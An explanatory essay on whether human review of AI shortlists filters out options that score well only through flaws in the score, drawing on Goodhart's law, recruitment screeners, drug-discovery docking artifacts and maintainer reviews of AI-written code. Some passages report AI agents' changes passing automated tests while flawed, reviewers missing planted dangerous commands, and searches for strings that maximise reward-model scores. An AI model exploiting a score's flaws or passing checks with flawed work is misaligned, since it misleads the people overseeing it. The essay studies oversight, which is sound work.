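# Whether human sign-off on AI shortlists catches options that only score well

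## What a sign-off step does and how to tell a filter from a rubber stamp

In human sign-off on an AI shortlist, software searches a large set of options, scores each one and passes the highest scorers to a person, who approves or rejects them before anything takes effect. Employers hire this way, and programmers do something similar when they decide whether a coding assistant may run a command. The arrangement is appealing because nobody can read 10,000 job applications carefully, and few firms want a program to hire people on its own.

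It is much harder to see whether the reviewer makes a difference. The score is only a proxy for what the organisation wants, so some options may rank near the top because of a flaw in the score. A reviewer might reject those options, or might approve nearly everything, in which case the organisation would get much the same results sooner without a reviewer.

### From 10,000 applicants to five names

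The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK. Its *Key findings* (2026) on automated recruitment gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes an assessment of personality traits that the company considers desirable for the work. Suppose that all 10,000 applicants to such a company are eligible and, to keep the numbers small, that one recruiter has to sign off five names.

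The 10,000 applicants are the candidate pool, and N is their number. The company's target is people who will do the job well over the next few years, which it can't observe on the day it chooses. So the software computes a proxy score for each applicant from test answers and application forms, using weights that the company picked for traits such as adaptability. It sorts the pool by this score and puts the top k, here five, on a dashboard as the shortlist. In the sign-off, the recruiter opens the five profiles and approves or rejects each one. The company learns the outcome months later, and only for the people it hired.

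Real employers run something close to this. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most saw their tools as supporting a human decision, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand. The ICO disputes that in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report. In one case study, the tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but reads the greens first, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO calls those rejections rubber-stamped. The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them or look at outcomes, so this is evidence about habits, not the quality of hires.

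The ICO's complaint is mostly about the bottom of the ranking, where good applicants may go unread. Managers did most of their reading near the top, where false high scorers appear. These are options that rank highly because they exploit an error in the score. The ICO's findings therefore suggest that sign-off is a somewhat better guard against bad picks than the phrase "rubber stamp" implies.

The legal test also differs from the practical one. The ICO asks whether a person has real influence over the decision, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A recruiter could arguably pass that test and still be useless as a safeguard. They might read all five files closely and feel free to reject any of them, but if nothing in the files distinguishes good applicants from bad, they would approve both at the same rate, as they would by drawing lots.

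### Why a high score can mislead

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. "Goodhart's law" is now a loose name for several different failures, which Garrabrant (2017) sorted into four types in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Regressional and extremal Goodhart matter most for a shortlist, and a reviewer should respond to them in nearly opposite ways.

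Regressional Goodhart comes from luck. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write the score M as the goal G plus random noise. Anyone who selects for a high M selects for a high G and also for lucky noise, so the winners' true quality tends to fall short of their scores. How far short depends on how noisy the score is. If G and the noise are independent, both follow bell curves, and the noise averages zero, then

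expected G = average + (M − average) × (variance of G) / (variance of G + variance of noise)

With equal variances, an applicant who scores 20 points above average should turn out about 10 points above average. The score overstates how good the applicant is, but the applicant is still a better bet than anyone lower on the list. Garrabrant considers this by far the most benign of the four forms and advises picking the option with the highest score anyway.

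The luck can be large. In Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026), a campaign group tested two commercial CV-screening tools by sending the same CV to ten identical adverts for a legal officer. One of the tools, Talenteria, scored it anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. With a pass mark of 6, two of the ten copies would have failed. (The testers used free trials, and Talenteria says that it has since updated its models and scoring, so the exact spread may be out of date.)

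If this is the only kind of error, a recruiter has little to fix. The software's ranking is the right one given the information it has, so swapping the first candidate for the fourth on a hunch makes the expected hire worse. The recruiter can help only by adding information that the score lacks. Garrabrant suggests using a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's, which at least gives an unbiased estimate of how good the top candidate is. A person reading the file might serve as that second proxy.

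In extremal Goodhart, the relation between score and target no longer holds at extreme values. The standard example is height in basketball, which helps within the normal range. Robert Wadlow, whose pituitary disorder made him the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. This is a different kind of failure from a tall player turning out slightly worse than hoped.

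Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways in which this happens. In one, whoever built the score fitted a simple formula to ordinary cases, leaving out terms that are small for those cases but grow large at the extremes. In the other, the relationship between the score and the goal changes at a threshold, so that the goal equals the score plus one constant below it and plus a different constant above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can take.

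The top of a ranking can be unreliable even when nobody cheats. In a geometric version of Garrabrant's abstract example, every feasible option is a point inside a large circle. The score increases from left to right and the target from bottom to top, and most points cluster around the centre along a rising diagonal, so moving right from the centre usually means moving up. But the rightmost point of the circle is level with its centre, so the option with the highest possible score has only an average value on the target.

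Among ordinary applicants, those whose CVs share more words with the job advert probably have more of the relevant experience, but the CVs that share the most words may come from people who pasted the advert into a chatbot. Privacy International had ChatGPT write such a CV from the job description. It named no employers or universities, and its education section still had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". For a technologist post, Talenteria never scored this CV below 4.4 or the human-written CV above 3.3. The testers suspect keyword matching but can't confirm it, because Talenteria doesn't publish its weights. Either way, the scoring error puts this CV above a better one, and a person who reads as far as the education section will catch it.

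The remaining forms are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the score directly without changing the target. In adversarial Goodhart, other people learn what the score rewards and supply it. For example, Cawley reports in *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (2026) that some applicants rewrite their CVs to get past the software.

The forms often occur together, and a high score on a dashboard looks the same whichever one produced it. The recruiter's shortlist of five may include four decent candidates whose scores are too high and one who should not be on the list.

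### Detection, false rejection and the odds rule

An option is bad here if the company would refuse it knowing how it would turn out. A decent applicant with a lucky score is not bad in this sense. The detection rate, d, is the share of bad options the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate, f, is the share of good options the reviewer rejects. Both rates count only decisions, so a recruiter who feels uneasy about a CV but approves it adds nothing to d.

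Say that b bad options and g good ones reach the reviewer. After review, b × (1 − d) bad ones and g × (1 − f) good ones remain. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds rule:

odds of bad to good after review = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The fraction on the right is the reviewer's entire effect on the mix. When d equals f, the fraction is 1 and the mix doesn't change, so the reviewer is a rubber stamp. This doesn't depend on leniency, since someone who rejects half of all applicants at random also has a fraction of 1.

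If 100 of 1,000 applicants shortlisted over many rounds of hiring are bad, a reviewer who rejects 90% of the bad applicants and 10% of the good ones (d = 0.9, f = 0.1) approves 10 bad applicants and 810 good ones. The bad share falls from 10% of the shortlist to 1.2% of the approved set. A reviewer with d = 0.136 and f = 0.03 also checks every name but approves about 86 bad applicants and 873 good ones, so the bad share falls only to 9.0%.

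Both pairs are illustrative: the first uses round numbers, and the second uses figures from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and that users in ordinary work reject 3% of permission prompts. That 3% covers both safe and unsafe prompts, so it is only a proxy for f.

*EduPanel* (2026) is a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among the system's outputs and had experts mark how far they agreed with each one. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If a reviewer removed options at those rates from a list that was 10% bad, 6.5% of the remaining options would be bad. That figure is only a rough guide, because marking agreement is not the same as approving a hire, but the example shows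 how a reviewer can catch many bad options and still let most of them through.

If each of the five applicants on the recruiter's shortlist independently has a 10% chance of being bad, there is a 41% chance that at least one is. The reviewer with d = 0.9 reduces the chance of approving at least one bad applicant to about 5%, and the reviewer with d = 0.136 reduces it to 36%.

False rejections matter mainly because the organisation loses good options. Raising f also makes the approved set slightly worse, if anything, because f is in the denominator, but the change is hardly visible when f is small. In the example above, the reviewer with d = 0.9 rejected 90 good applicants while stopping 90 bad ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad hire does compared with losing a good one, which the odds rule doesn't measure.

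The quality of the list matters as much as the quality of the reviewer. If the same reviewer gets a shortlist that is half bad, 10% of the options they approve will be bad, which is no better than the original list before review.

d depends on which bad options are on the list, not only on who reviews it. A recruiter who catches nearly every CV with a blank education section may catch hardly any with an invented degree from a plausible university. So a detection rate from a test on ordinary bad applicants may greatly overstate d for the bad applicants who rank at the top of 10,000. Sign-off works as a tail filter, meaning a step that rejects false high scorers much more often than good options, only if d is high for those applicants.

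### What an approval rate leaves open

An organisation can read its approval rate off a log, which makes it a natural thing to look at when someone asks whether the reviewers are doing their job. Unfortunately it settles almost nothing. If p is the share of the shortlist that is bad, then

approval rate = 1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

That is one known number and three unknown ones. Very different reviewers can all approve 97% of what they see:

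| Reviewer | Bad share of shortlist | d | f | Approval rate | Bad share of approved set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 3% | 1.00 | 0 | 97% | 0% |
| Reads nothing, rejects 3% at random | 3% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 97% | 3% |
| Catches some bad options, never rejects a good one | 10% | 0.30 | 0 | 97% | 7.2% |
| Reads nothing, rejects 3% at random | 10% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 97% | 10% |

A low approval rate is no better as evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied AI models that check other systems' work, and measured separately their sensitivity (how well they tell bad work from good) and their criterion (how much doubt they need before they reject). When the models also saw a record of the steps behind the work, they caught as many errors as before but rejected more correct work. Someone who looked only at the rejection rate might well have concluded that the models had become better reviewers.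 Poor sensitivity calls for a more capable reviewer, while a badly set criterion calls for recalibration. The study had no human participants, so the result is only an analogy for recruiters, although sensitivity and criterion are calculated the same way for people and models.

One possible cause of a low detection rate is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the system without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway.

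Either form would lower d, but a low d does not prove automation bias. The recruiter may have had no contrary evidence to find, or no time to look for it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the bias will be hard to prove in a working oversight system, partly because nobody can establish the right answer for many decisions. The same problem makes d and f hard to measure. A company that hires through a shortlist eventually discovers some of the bad applicants it approved, but it never sees how the people it rejected would have done, so it cannot tell which rejections were mistakes. In the programming and teaching-video studies, the experimenters avoided this by planting the errors, so they knew which options were bad before any reviewer saw them.

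## How a wider search changes what reaches the reviewer

A reviewer can only choose from the software's shortlist, which depends on how many options the software searched. Suppose a recruiter sees the five applicants with the highest scores. In a pool of 100, those five will have good scores. In a pool of a million, they will have scores that almost nobody gets. If those scores mostly reflect ability, the recruiter has less to catch than with the smaller pool. If they mostly reflect errors in the score, all five may be bad, and even a very careful recruiter can only reject them all.

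### When a wider search helps

Suppose that the target and the proxy score both follow bell curves across the candidate pool and have a correlation of 0.5. This is regressional Goodhart, with independent luck that has three times the variance of the target. The software picks the highest scorer out of N. In standard deviations above the pool average,

expected target value of the winner = correlation × expected score of the winner

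The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the winner's expected target value is half that, or 1.25.

| Candidate pool (N) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected target value | Chance that the winner is worse than the pool average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.3% |

A wider search finds better people here, although each hundredfold increase in the pool adds a bit less than the one before. The winner's score also overstates their quality by more as N grows, by 1.25 standard deviations at N = 100 and by 2.4 at N = 1 million. A company that compares its hires with their scores will therefore be more disappointed with the larger search, even though it hired better people.

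The reviewer's job also gets easier as the search widens. A reviewer trying to stop below-average hires would see one about every 12 rounds of hiring at N = 100, and one every several hundred rounds at N = 1 million.

Among the finalists, though, the score is less informative. In this example, its correlation with the target falls from 0.5 over the whole pool to about 0.18 within the top 1% and 0.11 within the top millionth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with bell-shaped errors this correlation tends to zero as selection gets stricter. It falls so slowly that they consider this only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. So a recruiter loses very little by choosing the fourth name over the first, but should still want all four names to come from the larger pool.

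The luck doesn't have to be independent of the target for this to work. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, keep the bell curves but let the error vary with the goal. They write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for the covariance of the two. Among options that score above a high cut-off m,

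expected goal ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The goal therefore rises with the cut-off as long as a + c is positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees this. If the error is independent of the goal, c is zero and the condition holds without this assumption. They call the result benign Goodhart because the score stops separating the top options while those options keep getting better.

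### When heavy-tailed errors undo the gain

Everything so far relied on the thin tails of the bell curve. Only 0.9% of values more than 4 standard deviations above average are also more than 5 above. An error that follows this curve can hardly ever produce an enormous score on its own, so someone with an enormous score is probably lucky and also rather good.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x², then 64% of the errors above 4 are also above 5. With errors like these, huge errors are much more common than huge talent, so once the cut-off is high enough, the options above it are mostly ordinary ones with one very large error.

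Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out exact conditions for both outcomes. In their model the score is the target plus an independent error, and the selector keeps every option that scores above a cut-off t. As t rises, the average target value of the options kept sinks back to the average of the whole pool if three things hold:

- The target has a finite average.
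- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. It means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very large value about twice as often as a single error does, because one of the two is nearly always responsible.
- Extreme target values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. For some number p greater than 1, t^p × (chance that the target exceeds t) / (chance that the error exceeds t) has to shrink to zero as t grows.

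They also prove that if the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes a vanishing fraction of the chance of an error above t, as it does for a bell curve, the average target value of the selected options grows without limit. This holds for any target with a finite average and no upper bound.

Exponential errors are the borderline case, because the fraction stays constant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through an example with such errors and a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average goal of the selected options first rises with the cut-off and then stays flat, after which raising the cut-off neither helps nor hurts.

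"Catastrophic" is a strong word for ending up at the pool average. With independent errors, a better option is always at least as likely to clear the cut-off as a worse one, so the selected options can't be worse on average than a random pick from the pool. Whether a random pick would be a disaster depends on the pool. Five random people from 10,000 eligible applicants might do a decent job, while five random chemicals would almost certainly not include a drug.

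Selection can do worse than chance if the bad options also have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, and the lower an option's goal, the larger its error tends to be. Selecting for a high score then drives the goal towards zero. In a version of their example where the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the options that score above 20 have an average goal of about 0.0025. Thinner tails make the goal fall faster in this family of distributions, so the danger depends on which options get the large errors as well as on how thick the tail is. Hiring may partly follow this pattern, because applicants with little experience have the most reason to let a chatbot pad their CVs.

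El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough limit on how selective to be when errors follow a power law. If ρ is the correlation between score and target over the whole pool, keeping a smaller share of the pool than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about half of the pool at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A recruiter who keeps five applicants out of 10,000 would need a correlation of about 0.9999999, and no hiring test comes close to that. The limit is crude, since it rules out any selection at a correlation of 0.5.

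So it matters a lot whether real scores have heavy-tailed errors, and the evidence on AI scorers is limited. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are AI models that grade another model's answers during training. They gave both models 30,000 strings of random text, and one of them another 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked bell-shaped, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but the highest scores they found were modest.

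The deliberate search is better evidence because random samples often miss rare flaws. If a flaw affects one option in 100,000, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 74% chance of missing it. A search through a billion options would find about 10,000 examples.

### A billion molecules and a misplaced hydrogen atom

The clearest record of this comes from drug discovery. A drug often works by sticking to a particular protein, and docking software estimates how well a small molecule would fit into a pocket on that protein. Chemists use it to search catalogues of molecules that nobody has made yet but a supplier could make to order. These catalogues grew from about 3.5 million molecules in 2016 to more than 29 billion in 2023.

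The docking score is a physics formula that approximates the forces between molecule and protein. It is not a trained AI model, so it is only an analogy for a CV screener, but the selection works the same way. The software scores the whole catalogue, and the chemists pay to have some of the high scorers made. Within months, laboratory tests show whether each molecule they picked sticks to the protein, whereas recruiters rarely get such clear results for the people they pick.

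Brian Shoichet's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, has run many of the largest searches. In 2023 it published a study of how the top of the ranking changes as the catalogue grows. The laboratory docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, which are proteins that pass signals into cells. It then drew random subsets from each set of results, ranging from 100,000 molecules to more than a billion, with 30 draws at each size.

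The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by a fairly steady amount with every tenfold increase in the pool, and showed no sign of levelling off. The score of the single best molecule improved faster, and the gap between it and the other scores widened in the largest pools.

The researchers found that these exceptionally high-scoring molecules owed their scores to flaws in the scoring formula, not to superb fits. Chemists call such molecules artifacts, and they are false high scorers in the sense used here. When 1.3 billion molecules were docked against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had the same kind of structural error. Many molecules can switch between forms that differ in where a hydrogen atom sits, and the software had used the wrong form, which made the fit look better than it was. Such artifacts were almost absent beyond the top 100,000, which is still less than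 0.01% of the pool.

This looks much more like extremal Goodhart than bad luck. The artifacts are rare in the pool but concentrated at the top of the ranking. The docking formula also overrates many ordinary molecules by modest amounts, but those appear throughout the ranking.

The holes are also hard to prevent. They differ from one protein to the next. For the dopamine D4 receptor, the main problem was molecules bent into shapes they wouldn't naturally hold, and for the serotonin 5-HT2A receptor it was molecules with wrong electrical charges and misplaced hydrogens. Chemists usually test their set-up on a smaller collection before a big search, but that test will probably miss an error that affects only a handful of molecules in a million. A company that tests a CV screener on last year's 500 applicants will probably miss rare errors for the same reason.

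### How quickly artifacts fill a shortlist

The laboratory illustrated the danger with an example in which one molecule in 100,000 in the pool is an artifact. For simplicity, every artifact outranks every other molecule, and everything else near the top is good. The chemists can test 100 molecules.

A pool of one million then contains 10 artifacts, which fill the first 10 places and leave 90 for good molecules. A pool of 10 million contains 100 artifacts, which fill all 100 places. A pool of one billion contains 10,000 artifacts, 100 times the number of places.

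By the odds rule, the reviewer with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, checking the shortlist after the ranking, divides the odds of bad to good options by nine. If half of the shortlist is bad, 10% of the approved options are bad. If 90% of it is bad, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so half of the approved options are bad. If the whole shortlist is bad, every approved option is bad, however good the reviewer.

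| Candidate pool (N) | Artifacts in the pool | Bad share of the top 100 | Bad share after review | Entries to read to reach 10 good options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10% | 1.2% | 20 |
| 5 million | 50 | 50% | 10% | 60 |
| 9 million | 90 | 90% | 50% | 100 |
| 10 million | 100 | 100% | 100% | 110 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10,010 |

In this example, review gets worse suddenly. With up to about 5 million options, the reviewer keeps the approved set fairly free of options that only score well. Doubling the pool once more leaves no good options on the shortlist, even though the reviewer's skill and the software stay the same.

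In general, a shortlist of k options fills up with artifacts once N reaches k divided by the artifact rate, so a shorter list fills sooner. In this example, a list of five would be full at N = 500,000. A hiring shortlist with five places for 10,000 applicants would be full once five applicants, or one in 2,000, had found a trick that beats every honest score. Nobody has measured that rate for hiring software.

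The organisation might notice the problem from a drop in the approval rate. The reviewer with d = 0.9 approves 82 of the top 100 at one million options and only 10 at ten million, and someone would probably ask why. But a reviewer who catches as little as the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands (d = 0.136, f = 0.03) approves about 96 at one million and 86 at ten million. All 86 are artifacts, but the drop from 96 is easy to overlook.

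An organisation that searches more widely must either keep the shortlist at a fixed length and let artifacts push out the good options, or read further down the ranking. The number of artifacts above the first good option grows in proportion to N, so finding 10 good options means reading 20 entries when N is one million, 110 at ten million and 10,010 at one billion. A recruiter who can read 20 CVs in a morning would need about two years of working mornings to read 10,010.

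Those reading depths also hold only if the reader recognises every artifact. The reviewer with d = 0.9 who reads all 10,010 entries would approve 1,000 artifacts and nine good options, so about 99% of the approved set would be bad. To reduce that to about half, the reviewer could miss only around one artifact in 1,000. With a wide search, the reviewer therefore needs a much higher detection rate as well as much more reading.

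In real rankings, some artifacts will score below some good options, so the drop will be gradual rather than sudden as in the example. The laboratory simulated this by drawing artifact scores from two different distributions, both overlapping with the scores of ordinary molecules. Artifacts still took over the top of the list as the pool grew. Some of the other entries near the top will also not be good. If only half of them were, the reading depths would be 30, 120 and 10,020, which is little change for the largest pool.

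The organisation could also search less, or change how it uses the ranking, for instance by picking from several rank ranges or rescoring the top options with a second method.

### Larger searches that found more

The biggest docking searches did not fail, so artifacts cannot simply have taken over. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (Liu, Mailhot and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison, reports a search that docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down antibiotics, and compares it with an earlier search of 99 million. The hit rate, meaning the share of tested molecules that blocked the enzyme, was twice as high in the larger search. The larger search also found more potent molecules and a wider variety of chemical structures, and hit rates rose steadily with the docking score, as the benign model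 predicts.

Liu and colleagues tested 1,521 molecules from the larger search but only 44 from the smaller one. According to the commentary *Virtual screening. Validated*, the hit rates were 22.4% for the larger search and 11.4% for the smaller. The second figure is five hits out of 44, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 24%, so on these numbers alone the doubling could be chance. Liu and colleagues also found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests. They found fifty times as many active molecules in the larger search, mostly because they tested about 30 times as many molecules from it.

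Later results make chance an unlikely explanation. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) searched 13.2 billion molecules for inhibitors of the same enzyme. Of the 187 molecules they compared from this search, 27 were strong inhibitors, against 11 of the 187 top-scoring molecules among those tested from the 1.7 billion search. For a different protein, *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger search again gave more potent finds, although the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller one.

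So wider searches seem to find better molecules, at least for some proteins. Importantly, the chemists did not simply test the molecules at the top of the ranking.

AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules. According to Mailhot and colleagues, in the search of 1.7 billion molecules Liu's team first removed those without the right charge from the ranking, then applied the usual chemical filters and had people inspect the candidates. The team chose some of the 1,521 molecules by hand and others by score alone, whereas in the search of 99 million they chose every molecule by hand. They used the charge rule in both searches. The rule draws on knowledge of the enzyme that the ranking didn't include, and it removed scoring artifacts as well as molecules with little chance of binding. In the top-scoring group of 727 molecules from the larger search, over 96% had the right charge,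 and most of the rest scored well only because of flaws in the scoring formula.

The search of 13.2 billion molecules relied even more on the same rule. Only 360 million molecules in that catalogue, less than 3%, had the right charge, and the chemists docked only those. About 50,000 scored above the team's threshold. Filters for chemical bonding, similarity and novelty reduced these to a few thousand groups of related molecules. After visual inspection, the team ordered 303 molecules, and the supplier could make 241 of them.

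The chemists also picked from further down the ranking than "top scorers" suggests. Mailhot and colleagues report that artifacts start to appear in roughly the top millionth of a search, and that hit rates are already high around the top hundred-thousandth. The top millionth is one molecule in a catalogue of one million, but about 13,000 in a catalogue of 13.2 billion, so a chemist who took the top 241 from the larger catalogue would pick entirely from the range where artifacts appear. The team instead spread its 241 picks evenly over the 50,000 molecules above its threshold, about three quarters of which rank below that range.

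Even so, many artifacts got through. *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a post on the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments, describes how Shoichet and collaborators used a second scoring method to recheck more than 1,400 molecules they had already tested from the search of 1.7 billion. The method flagged 268 as suspicious, and 262 of those had shown no activity. Nearly a fifth of the tests had therefore gone to probable artifacts, in a search that counts as a success. The team then made 128 very high-scoring molecules that were previously untested. Of these, 39 looked suspicious and none of them worked, while 51 of the other 89 did.

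About 30% of those high scorers were thus probable artifacts, compared with over 98% of the top 100 for the sigma-2 receptor. The gap may partly reflect the earlier filtering, but the formula's flaws also differ between proteins, so a hit rate from one target is weak evidence about another. None of these comparisons tested the unfiltered top of a ranking, which is what a recruiter gets when software passes on its five highest scorers.

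The order of the steps explains how the two sets of results fit together. A wider search adds both good options and artifacts. If a filter removes artifacts from the whole ranking before the shortlist is made, good options move up to take their places. A reviewer who sees only the shortlist can reject artifacts but can't replace them.

Suppose a filter of the first kind removes 90% of artifacts and hardly any good options. At 10 million options, the reviewer would otherwise get a shortlist of 100 artifacts. The filter removes 90 of them and good options take their places, so the reviewer gets a list that is 10% bad and can bring that down to about 1%. But the filter only offsets a tenfold increase in artifacts. At one billion options, 1,000 artifacts get through and fill the shortlist again.

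## What reviewers can see that the score misses

Each reviewer in the examples so far catches a fixed share of the bad options. A real reviewer may do much worse near the top of the ranking than elsewhere, because the bad options there are the ones whose faults the score missed. A recruiter who looks for the same things as the software will tend to miss the same faults in candidates.

To catch options that only score well, a reviewer needs evidence whose errors are independent of the score's errors. Such a reviewer is as likely to reject a bad option with a high score as an equally bad option with a low score.

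### Two recruiters and a polished CV

Suppose a large pool includes 1,000 bad applicants, of whom 800 look weak on paper and 200 look strong. The first recruiter goes by how well a CV reads, and rejects 90% of weak-looking applicants and 10% of strong-looking ones, whether or not they are any good. If this recruiter reviewed all 1,000 bad applicants, they would reject 720 of the weak-looking ones and 20 of the strong-looking ones, a detection rate of 0.74.

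In a test, the recruiter caught three quarters of the bad applicants. But the software also scores how well a CV reads, so everyone on the shortlist looks strong, and there the recruiter rejects 10% of the bad applicants and 10% of the good ones. Because the two rates are equal, the recruiter's review doesn't raise the share of good applicants among those approved.

The second recruiter ignores the CV and phones each applicant's former manager. After these calls, the recruiter rejects 60% of bad applicants and 10% of good ones. Polishing a CV doesn't change what the manager says.

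| Recruiter | d for ordinary bad applicants | d for bad applicants on the shortlist | Bad share after review, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the CV | 0.74 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Phones a former manager | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.7% |

A company that tested both recruiters on ordinary applicants would keep the wrong one.

Reviewers' evidence has to be informative about the target as well as independent of the score. A coin toss is independent of the score, but it provides no information about the target.

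Most reviewers probably fall somewhere between the two recruiters, sharing some of the score's errors but not all. Bell curves show how quickly the overlap makes a reviewer redundant. Let the score be the target plus an error, and let the reviewer's impression be the target plus another error. The target and both errors have the same variance, and r is the correlation between the errors. The score alone leaves half of the variance in the target unexplained. The score and the impression together leave

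unexplained share = (1 + r) / (3 + r)

This figure is 33% when the errors are independent, 43% when they correlate at r = 0.5, and 49% at r = 0.9, where the second opinion adds almost nothing. In all three cases, this reviewer alone is exactly as accurate as the software.

In some cases, reviewers can catch options that only score well more often than they catch ordinary weak ones, because the trick that raised the score also left a visible sign. For example, the CV that ChatGPT wrote for Privacy International contained a placeholder, which may well make CVs like it easier to catch.

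It isn't always obvious in advance which checks are independent. *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets* describes a search for existing drugs that might work against four bacterial targets. The docking score favoured large molecules at every target, so the same few big drugs ranked highest for unrelated proteins, while drugs known to work ranked in the middle. The researchers then simulated the docked molecules to see which stayed in place, but that check also failed to pick out the known drugs. At three of the four targets, the known drug differed from the high scorers in whether particular hydrogen bonds lasted through the simulation. The panel was small, so this is more an illustration than a finding.

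Whether a check is useful depends on which score it is checking. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a review, suggests docking as a second filter for molecules designed by a different kind of model. In Shoichet's searches, the docking score was the proxy that needed checking, so docking could not serve as an independent check.

### Maintainers reading code that passed its tests

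An open-source software project usually has a few maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge into the shared code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers to review 296 changes that AI agents had written. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the others work on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, a testing tool.

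The changes were attempts at 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. The proxy score is whether the changed code passes automated tests, and the target is a change that the project would want to keep. For its main analysis, METR used only reviews of changes that had passed. The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub much as they would any other code, and METR didn't tell them who had written it. They accepted each change or gave a reason for sending it back.

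METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged at the time, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore expresses its results as a share of this baseline. On that basis, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Averaged over five models, the maintainers' pass rate was 24 percentage points below the tests' (standard error 2.7), or 35 points below without the adjustment.

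So the maintainers who read the code objected to much that running it had not revealed, even though they knew it had passed an automated grader. It is harder to say how good a filter they were. The human-written changes give a rough idea of f, since the maintainers rejected 32% of them even though all had been good enough for their own projects. With only 47 such changes, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A false rejection does less harm here than in hiring, because a programmer can fix the change and resubmit it. The maintainers judged the average human-written change to be about 90% of the way to mergeable.

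The detection rate is a bigger problem, because dividing by 68% gives the right share of bad changes only if the maintainers catch every bad one. Suppose instead that they catch 80% of the bad changes, reject 32% of the good ones and accept 34% overall, which is half the baseline. Then about 71% of the changes that passed the tests were bad, and so were about 42% of those the maintainers accepted. METR can't rule this out, because the maintainers' verdict was also its standard for good code.

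Some of the maintainers' objections were that a change didn't solve the problem or broke something else. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), tests miss such errors because some never run the changed code and others accept behaviour that looks right without checking everything the problem required. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier estimates of how often this happens. In one study, 7.8% of the passing changes from three systems were wrong. In another, 12.75% of one system's changes passed despite being wrong. Those figures are far below half, so many of the objections in METR's study were probably about the quality of the code, although the studies covered different systems.

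Code can have flaws that no test of the program's behavior will detect. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. For now, the program prints the same text either way. If someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the error output. A maintainer can see this problem by reading a few lines of code.

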